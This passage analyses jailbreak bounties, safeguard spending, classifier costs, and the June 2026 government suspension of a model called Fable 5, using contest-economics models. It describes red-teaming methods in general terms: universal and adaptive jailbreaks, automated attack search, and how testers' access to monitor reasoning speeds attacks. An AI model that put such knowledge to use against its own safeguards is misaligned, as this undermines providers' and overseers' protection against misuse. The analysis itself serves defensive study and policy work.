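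There is some evidence that weaker hunters drop out as models get harder to break. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models. In the company's first competition, in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said that keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work. He attributes the decline mainly to the technical skill needed to attack AI agents, which raises $c_A e_A$. More robust models also lower $p$, and either change would discourage people from taking part.

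Anthropic had the same difficulty with its private bounty, which it continued as hourly-paid testing because the task was hard and it wanted to keep participants engaged. The entry condition explains the difficulty, since even at the upper limit of a 0.15% chance of success per submission, a reward of 50,000 dollars would make each submission worth only 75 dollars on average, or 45 minutes of skilled work. To keep the same hunters interested, a provider has to raise the reward as fast as the chance of success falls. Rewards for universal jailbreaks have a little more than tripled since 2024, while Davies's figures for expert time rose about 40-fold between two models.

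Paying hunters by the hour brings them back because they no longer risk earning nothing, but it also removes the posted price. The search then shows how many hours of testing the safeguards withstood, and the testers have less to gain from succeeding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, reports on hired testers and automated attacks and gives no bounty results. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The same calculation as before implies an average of more than about 25 hours per universal jailbreak. This is a much weaker bound than the one from the public bounty, although an hour of professional testing should count for more.

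### Who stays away

These bounds apply only to people who took part. If the most skilled attackers stay away, 2,000 failures don't show what those attackers could do.

A provider's own bounty clearly doesn't collect everything that hunters know. Some hunters prefer to publish. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that a researcher published what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only information already available elsewhere. Other hunters sell or report their findings to someone else. In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, 0DIN, a separate bounty program for generative AI, says that 11 jailbreaks in its catalog worked on Fable 5 before the model's suspension. However, 0DIN has an interest in a high count, and some of those jailbreaks may be minor.

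In their August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI blame the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, and their biology bounties require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he got only an automated reply.

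These rules affect both sides of the entry condition. Suppose a hunter values the fame of a universal jailbreak at 20,000 dollars. To that hunter, a reward of 50,000 dollars under permanent secrecy is worth no more than 30,000 with the right to publish. If the hunter has a 2% chance of success, secrecy reduces the effort worth spending by 400 dollars. Legal risk adds to the cost. Testing for harmful answers breaks most providers' terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that promises not to sue may not cover jailbreaks, since the programs that offer them often exclude jailbreaks. Under its security bounty, for example, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the program's rules, but jailbreaks are out of scope.

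Providers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and admitting a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. A hunter who expects a provider to play down a report will assume a lower chance of payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may make matters worse, since a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence.

Secrecy has a purpose, because a jailbreak that anyone can copy is dangerous until the provider fixes it, and perhaps afterward if the fix is narrow or the technique works on other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and object mainly to how long the agreements last and how much they cover. They want providers to let hunters describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to allow reports to governments and other affected developers. They also ask providers to publish grading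 criteria, keep reporting channels open all year, and regularly share jailbreak data with each other.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and pay rewards from a common fund. Schechter's market included a similar trusted third party to protect hunters' anonymity, rank the weaknesses and stop the producer from refusing payment on false grounds. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has been a coordinator of this kind for conventional software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that center, but it works only if the developers cooperate. A clearinghouse would also address Bono's worry that a company has little reason to warn its rivals, because the clearinghouse would send the warnings itself.

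Gleave's organization tests models for several of these developers, and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored, so neither is a neutral observer. But their complaint about secrecy is easy to check against the programs' own rules, and OpenAI still requires a nondisclosure agreement in its July announcement.

Providers have met some of these demands. OpenAI's biology bounty now runs all year. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic launched its program for cyberattack jailbreaks, together with a draft of its grading scale. Anyone can submit without a secrecy agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the program pays nothing. Hunters who submit to the two leading companies can therefore get money for a biology jailbreak or public credit for a cyberattack jailbreak, but not both for the same find.

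Google rejects a disclosure program for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the buttons, but found no way to describe a technique and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report.

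## What providers spend and how they react when the stakes rise

Rewards for outsiders are a small part of what a provider spends on safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists the company's other measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that got past the live ones. Staff vet the businesses that need access without classifiers, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Engineers can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days of a new jailbreak. The computing used by the classifiers is the only part of this spending that is public in any detail.

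### The computing cost of classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's first generation of jailbreak classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve users, or about 24 cents for every dollar spent on running the model. An early prototype, built mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that uses much less compute. They first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that checks both together, which was harder to get past but used 50% more compute. Next they had a small classifier screen everything and pass only about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final version, a "probe" does the first screening using the model's internal activity, and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.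 The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces this activity anyway.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

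If the last generation of classifiers used 23.7% as much computing as the model itself, the newest system uses about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used slightly different classifiers on different models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, puts the classifiers at close to 5% of total serving costs for some models. The same calculation gives about 6.6% for the third system in the table, so Amodei's figure may describe classifiers older than the probe.

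The improvement in refusals is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. The older one is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The newer one is a share of all queries over a month. In the table, refusals fall by only about a third from the previous generation to the newest, and the newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

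The unit cost of defense, $c_D$, has fallen sharply. The Tullock model predicts that a provider well ahead of its attackers will respond mostly by spending less, adding little defense. Anthropic seems to have taken most of the gain as savings. It had economized in the same way in 2025, when it acknowledged that the classifiers in its products were smaller than those it had tested in public and might be less robust.

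### Staff, false positives and lost sales

Labor may well cost more than computing. Anthropic says it doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff before Fable 5's launch by moving people from other teams, so it gave up the work they would have done there, and its total payroll may not have changed. After the launch, the company added a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs.

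False positives reduce a provider's revenue. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. Tech Jack Solutions reports Anthropic's estimate that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a figure of 2% from a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 costs 50 dollars per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), compared with 25 dollars for Anthropic's Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). If 5% of Fable 5's output moved to Opus at Opus prices, revenue from Fable 5's output would fall by 2.5%. That loss is several times the estimated cost of running the newest classifiers, and it doesn't include revenue lost from customers who leave.

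Monitoring can drive customers away too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

Wide blocking also allows an earlier launch. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The company instead launched with a very broad one, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules and retraining it. Even after the August update, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, so much of the burden still fell on professional biologists.

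A provider can reduce false positives by hiding its safeguards, but Anthropic reversed course two days after trying this. It launched Fable 5 with invisible safeguards against some requests for help developing advanced AI models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. After users objected, Anthropic apologized, made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that further changes might cause more false positives. Visible defenses can deter attackers, as the models with a first mover predict, but attackers can also practice against them.

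### From a budget to an implied stake

Under the equal-share rule, each side in a Tullock contest with $r = 1$ spends a share $p(1-p)$ of its stake. Anyone who knew a provider's budget and its break-in rate could therefore work backward to the stake:

$$V_D = \frac{c_D e_D}{p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a provider spends $50 million a year on safeguards and faces a 10% chance of a damaging break-in (both figures are invented). The implied stake is $50 million divided by 0.09, or about $556 million. The table keeps the budget at $50 million and varies the break-in chance and the model.

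| Model | Implied stake if $p$ = 1% | If $p$ = 10% | If $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, $r = 1$, both sides at once | 5.1 billion | 556 million | 200 million |
| Tullock, $r = 0.5$, both sides at once | 10.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 400 million |
| All-pay, both sides at once | 5 billion | 500 million | 100 million |
| Tullock, $r = 1$, provider first | 101 million | 111 million | 200 million |

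When break-ins are rare, the order of play matters far more than the choice between the Tullock and all-pay contests. A provider that moves first is willing to spend up to half its stake on deterrence, so a given budget may imply a much smaller stake. If the provider deters every attack, its budget shows only that its stake is at least twice the budget, or 100 million dollars in this case. The budget then measures the attacker's stake, which determines how much deterrence costs.

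The largest providers probably spend more than 50 million dollars. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed 47 billion dollars in May 2026. If half of that revenue went to serving customers, and classifiers made up 1% of serving costs, the classifiers alone would cost 235 million dollars a year. At a 10% break-in chance, the implied stake would be 2.6 billion dollars. However, the one-half share is a guess, and not every model has the same classifiers.

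### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyber defense partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. He then spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

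Sources disagree about what happened on June 12. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The export-control order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

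Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

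The lost sales were probably modest for a company of this size. If Fable 5 would have brought in 5% of Anthropic's revenue, 18 days offline cost about $116 million. The true figure may be lower, because subscribers were due to get the model at no extra charge until June 22 and many customers could use Opus instead.

The threat to the company's value was larger. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so even a 0.1% fall would have cost them nearly $1 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated what Anthropic would be worth after a stock market listing. It kept its central estimate at about $1.1 trillion but cut its pessimistic estimate from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the order, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. The provider's stake $V_D$ therefore consisted largely of a small chance of a very large loss, which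 is hard to measure from sales.

### The dispute over the order

Administration officials argued that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities in a model more capable than any other. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's capabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The report also described officials' distrust after Anthropic widened access to an earlier Mythos model.

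Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. It warned that if all providers had to withdraw models over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would halt.

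The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Tests on weaker models show that what Amazon's researchers obtained was widely available, but they don't establish what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique capabilities, and the government published no evidence to the contrary.

Outside security researchers mostly sided with Anthropic. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a review of Amazon's report by Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work, that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the order. They argued that other models,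 including Chinese ones, could do similar work, and that defenders needed the best tools available.

The new classifier partly contradicts Moussouris, since Anthropic did block the technique. But the extra false positives in coding and debugging are the kind of damage she predicted. If harmful and harmless requests look alike, a provider can block 99% of attempts at one technique by also blocking some legitimate requests, and the 99% figure alone does not show how many.

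### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version when Fable 5 returned. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

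- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, but it would be serious if no other tool could find the flaw.

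The scale's factors resemble the attacker's terms in the contest model. Capability gain and breadth determine what a jailbreak is worth to an attacker ($V_A$), while ease of weaponization and discoverability determine what it costs to obtain and use ($c_A$). A severe jailbreak is therefore one with a high $V_A/c_A$, the numerator of $k$. The scale leaves out the provider's losses, which can be large even when the severity rating is low. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding would probably rate CJS-0, yet it led to the provider's best product being taken off the market.

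This also gives Anthropic an interest in the outcome. If governments adopt the scale, providers will lose less from minor jailbreaks, which reduces $V_D$ without making any model harder to break. A penalty based on real harm still gives a provider better incentives than one based on publicity, so Anthropic's interest does not make the scale wrong. But whether a jailbreak counts at all depends on how much capability it is judged to add, and a provider grading its own model has a reason to judge that gain low.

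### Whether the larger stake raised spending

The order raised the provider's stake by showing that even a minor jailbreak could shut down a leading model. Contest models predict different responses to a higher stake. In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, doubling $V_D$ raises the provider's spending by 1% if $k$ is 0.01, but by 78% if the sides start out even. Spending does not change for a provider that moves first and already deters every attack, nor does a stronger provider's average spending in the all-pay contest.

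A large reaction would therefore suggest that Anthropic was not far ahead of its attackers. That is plausible for minor jailbreaks, which people find much more easily than universal ones, and these are the jailbreaks that the order made expensive for the company.

| What Anthropic changed | When | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled staff on cyber safeguards | Month before launch | A more capable model is worth more to attackers |
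| Blocked more harmless requests | At launch | Wide blocking allowed an earlier launch |
| Trained a classifier against the reported technique | Between June 12 and June 30 | The government demanded a fix |
| Planned round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports | Announced June 30 | Reputation with customers and officials |
| Promised the government early access, staff and computing power | Announced June 30 | Existing cooperation |
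| Drafted a severity scale | Published in July | Talks with the government; smaller losses from minor jailbreaks |
| Narrowed its blocking of biology requests | August 7 | Research already under way |

The first two changes came before the suspension, so it cannot explain them. They better fit the prediction, from the running example, that doubling the *attacker's* stake nearly doubles the provider's spending. Anthropic doubled its staff on these safeguards just before releasing a model with much stronger hacking abilities, which made a jailbreak more valuable to attackers. But this is one observation about one team, and Anthropic may also have expected a jailbreak to do it more damage.

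The retrained classifier is the clearest reaction to the order, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic chose its response, because officials had demanded that it either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A contest model can treat the threat of a longer ban as part of $V_D$, but a company that was only obeying the government would have trained the same classifier.

Reputation is also part of $V_D$, so it is an alternative to the contest explanation only when a provider pays for something visible that does not improve security. Monitoring reports around the clock probably improves security, since it lets the company start repairs sooner. Anthropic says that some of the promises to the government build on nearly two years of joint testing, and that it had been working closely with officials for ten weeks when the order ended.

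In August, two months after the order, Anthropic instead relaxed its biology blocking. This does not contradict the prediction, because the order concerned cybersecurity and a more precise classifier gives the same protection with fewer false positives. It does show that how much a provider blocks is a poor measure of its effort, since a provider that invests more in research may block less.

The changes show a provider reacting within weeks when a jailbreak becomes expensive. They do not show that Anthropic's total spending rose, because it moved people between teams and has not published its budgets from before and after. A better test would compare providers that faced the same new risk. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear that a similar order would cost it billions. OpenAI doubled its reward for biology jailbreaks in July, but it was also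 launching a more capable model, so the same two explanations apply.

### Why other providers may spend less

Amodei notes that not every provider uses classifiers, and FAR.AI found that universal jailbreaks cost far less on some leading models than on others. One possible reason is that these providers have less at stake. Their models may earn less, and officials said they were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos or above.

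But smaller stakes do not necessarily make a provider more vulnerable. If provider and attacker both have a tenth as much at stake, both spend a tenth as much and the chance of a break-in stays the same. The price of a jailbreak also falls to a tenth, so a low price is not proof of neglect. In the Tullock equilibrium with $r = 1$, that price is

$$C = \frac{V_A}{(1+k)^2}.$$

Grok 4.5 cost 58 dollars in API charges per jailbreak, or 358 dollars including three hours of labor at 100 dollars an hour. If an attacker values the jailbreak at 400 dollars, $k$ is about 0.06 and the provider usually wins. At 10,000 dollars, $k$ is about 4.3 and the attacker wins four times in five. Judging whether a provider defends too little therefore requires estimating what its model can do for an attacker.

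Defense may also cost some providers more. The computing cost of classifiers grows with traffic, but research staff cost much the same however many customers a company has. A safeguards team that costs 50 million dollars a year would take about 0.1% of revenue at Anthropic's size and 5% at a company with 1 billion dollars in revenue. Computing cost is now a weaker reason to go without classifiers, because Anthropic has published the method behind its cheaper ones, and any provider that runs its own model can read the internal activity that a probe needs. A provider that competes by refusing less may worry more about false positives, since its customers can easily switch.

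The last reason is that other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a break-in would do 1 billion dollars of damage, of which the provider bears 100 million. The attacker's stake is also 100 million dollars, unit costs are equal and $θ = 1$, so $k = 1$. A provider that moves first spends 25 million dollars, and the attacker has a 50% chance of breaking in. The expected damage is 500 million dollars, of which the provider bears 50 million. If the provider had to bear all the damage, $k$ would fall to 0.1, and it would spend 100 million dollars to deter the attack completely. The extra 75 million dollars of defense would prevent 500 million dollars of expected damage.

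Third-party harm matters much less when the attacker is weak. If the attacker's stake is 1 million dollars, the same provider would spend 1 million to deter the attack out of self-interest, and making it bear the full damage would not change that amount. In this model, the provider underinvests only when $k$, calculated from its private stake, exceeds one half. Underinvestment is therefore a problem mainly with well-funded attackers, such as state weapons programs, and with providers that lose little when someone misuses their models.

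Amodei fears that competition will make the problem worse. Each company could cut its costs by removing its classifiers while the public bore most of the risk, and no single company can stop the others from doing so. The saving on computing is less than 1% of serving costs, so companies may be more tempted by the chance to win customers who are tired of false positives.

Anthropic's prospectus, issued to investors before its stock market listing, somewhat supports this worry. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to everyone else. That is weak evidence about safeguards, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes a more specific criticism. On his reading, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety,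 and it will slow development of its most capable models only if the whole industry does.

Regulation could make providers bear more of the harm. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models in areas including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and would let the government block or reverse a release. In a contest model, this raises $V_D$ for every provider it covers, so none gains an advantage over the others by neglecting its safeguards. The Fable 5 order also raised $V_D$, but only for one company and over a jailbreak that may have added nothing to an attacker's abilities. A provider that expects more such orders has a reason to focus on weaknesses likely to alarm officials, even if others could do more harm.

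## How fast defenses improve

A provider's return on its spending depends on how quickly its safeguards improve compared with the attacks on them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by timing its own experts as they search for universal jailbreaks.

### Expert hours per jailbreak

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

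AISI found differences almost as large between models of the same age, and even within one model. Davies gives approximate times for these.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms compared with biology | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two providers, biology | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

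Open-weight models were jailbroken about as quickly as the less well-defended hosted ones. AISI attributes the gap between providers mainly to how much each company invests and which of its systems get the best safeguards. The gap between areas of harm also arises because few people have a legitimate use for the most dangerous biology, so a provider can block it without upsetting many customers.

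More capable models were only slightly harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31), so the link is weak but probably not zero. Greater capability can also weaken defenses, because a strong model may understand a disguised request that a weaker monitoring system misses.

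The jump from 10 minutes to seven hours is a poor basis for a forecast. AISI doesn't name the two systems, and if they came from different companies, much of the gap could be due to the company rather than the date. Each system also has only one search time. Suppose search times follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every hour of work had the same chance of success. If the two systems were equally secure, the second would then take at least 42 times as long to break about 2% of the time. The second system was probably harder to break, especially since the public attack was no longer enough, but a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

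Another 42-fold increase would have raised the time to about 290 hours within six months. AISI's published results for 2026 show no comparable increase, although they concern cyberattacks rather than biology. In the spring, its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) disclosed that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

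Claude Fable 5 did better at resisting jailbreaks. AISI made only partial progress in jailbreaking it, and Anthropic said that, as of mid-June, no tester had found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing by AISI, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff.

Six hours for a cyber jailbreak may still be progress. If cyberattacks were among the "other harms" that took 10 minutes in 2025, the time has risen about 36-fold, and the improvement has spread from biology to cyber instead of continuing in biology. AISI doesn't say which harms took 10 minutes, so the published figures don't show whether this happened.

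AISI's times also understate how long an ordinary attacker would need. For GPT-5.6, its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, see the exact wording of its policies, and learn immediately which classifier had flagged a request. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. This access helps testers find weaknesses, but it makes the times hard to compare between providers or years unless the access stays the same.

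The series may also have more gaps in the future. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Three versions of one defense

The table shows OpenAI's progress in 2026. It combines AISI's tests with figures that OpenAI published for its September model GPT-6 Astra and the two models before it. The first two rows give the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks that each model resisted.

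| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks resisted | 57% | 59% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks resisted | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Harmless biology requests refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Results of outside testing | AISI: universal jailbreak in six hours | AISI: universal jailbreaks in every round | Four private firms: none that met OpenAI's criteria |

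The rates measure the models' own refusals, without the classifiers that protect them in use. They barely improved between the first two models, and in biology they got worse, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable. For Sol, OpenAI put its effort into the surrounding system, adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the improvement in refusals to new training techniques. Both releases fit AISI's finding that robustness follows investment rather than capability.

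However, a fixed set of jailbreaks overstates a new model's resistance, because its developer can train against similar attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an independent study, tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and used three AI judges to check every apparent success. Disguising the requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and most successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on the last. A model that resists 97% of known jailbreaks may therefore be much weaker against an attacker who adapts.

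The last row of the table compares results from different testers, but private firms tested both of the newer models, GPT-5.6 and Astra. They reported problems with GPT-5.6 that OpenAI fixed before launch, and found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. Astra's safeguards are therefore probably better, although OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits.

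The improvement came with some extra false positives. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The effect on security work was larger. With standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, compared with 92% in a program for vetted defenders.

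False positives from Anthropic's classifiers rose with the launch of Fable 5, which had a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and later fell. Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks, so Anthropic again chose a wide margin, but its classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than those of the less capable Opus 5. False positives measured at launch can therefore overstate a defense's lasting burden on legitimate users.

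### New models, patches and automated searches

Defenses improve at three speeds. The slowest is the release of a better-defended model, and even that has become quick. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6.

Patches for known jailbreaks are usually faster. Anthropic can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, though the retrained classifier for Fable 5 took up to 18. OpenAI gives no typical time, but its private testers got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3 and it fixed everything they reported by the launch on July 9, so no fix took more than about five weeks. Some jailbreaks may take much longer to fix. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's severity rating if it exploits a basic capability of the model and has no quick fix.

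The time taken to patch a jailbreak is also weak evidence of how fast defenses improve unless someone checks that the patch works. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but AISI could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and addressed the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI still expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

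The effect of patch times depends on how quickly attackers find something new. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a new jailbreak whenever the provider fixes the old one, and the provider notices each jailbreak at once. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

$$\frac{\text{repair time}}{\text{repair time} + \text{search time}}.$$

If finding a jailbreak takes one working day, roughly the six hours that AISI needed for GPT-5.5, a provider that takes 10 days to repair it is exposed 91% of the time. Cutting repairs to one day reduces this to 50%. If finding a jailbreak instead takes 330 hours (about 41 working days), the lower bound from Anthropic's public bounty, the provider is exposed 20% of the time with 10-day repairs and 2% with one-day repairs. Faster patching therefore reduces exposure by a larger proportion when jailbreaks are hard to find. Real exposure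 could be higher, because attackers can keep a jailbreak secret, or lower, if each repair also blocks related attacks.

The third kind of improvement is automated red-teaming, in which a provider uses AI to search for jailbreaks before attackers find them. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on this for GPT-5.6, measured in hours on an A100, an older AI chip. At an assumed rental price of 1.50 dollars an hour, that would cost about 1 million dollars. The best universal jailbreak from this search let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and the figure fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The attack therefore had almost no jailbreak tax, meaning it barely reduced the model's capability, so stopping it depended entirely on the safeguards.

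Even after a search on this scale, AISI's experts could break the model with hours of work. Skilled people apparently find weaknesses that automated searches miss, at least for now. For Astra, OpenAI counted 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of its automated testing. This figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, which had become more efficient, so OpenAI did not necessarily search less than before.

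Old jailbreaks can return when a provider trains a new model. OpenAI now tests each release against the jailbreaks it already knows, much as Majumdar and Chavan recommend. It found no material regressions in Astra, and systematic variations on established attacks produced no working exploits. But the earlier fall from 11.5% to 5.8% in biology means that some attacks GPT-5.5 had resisted got past GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI's classifiers may have caught them. FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's next model.

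### The speed of attack

Attackers improve too. Davies reports that whenever providers made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expects determined adversaries to do the same. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The hours experts spent in AISI's earlier tests may therefore overstate the human labor that an attacker with good software needs.

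OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, learned by practicing against other models and uses computing more efficiently than earlier methods. It is better at prompt injection than at the jailbreaks considered here. Attackers can also use the general approach, and $c_A$ will fall as they adopt it. But providers have one lasting advantage in automated search, because they can read their own monitors' reasoning and policies, while outsiders see only the final response.

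Whether attacks have become cheaper depends on whether one tracks a particular technique or the search for at least one universal jailbreak. A particular technique usually becomes less effective against well-defended models. Fixed disguises, for example, failed almost completely against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Finding a universal jailbreak takes more expert time than it did in the 10-minute case, but AI tools are taking over part of that work. FAR.AI's dollar prices come from a single month, so they can't show which effect is larger.

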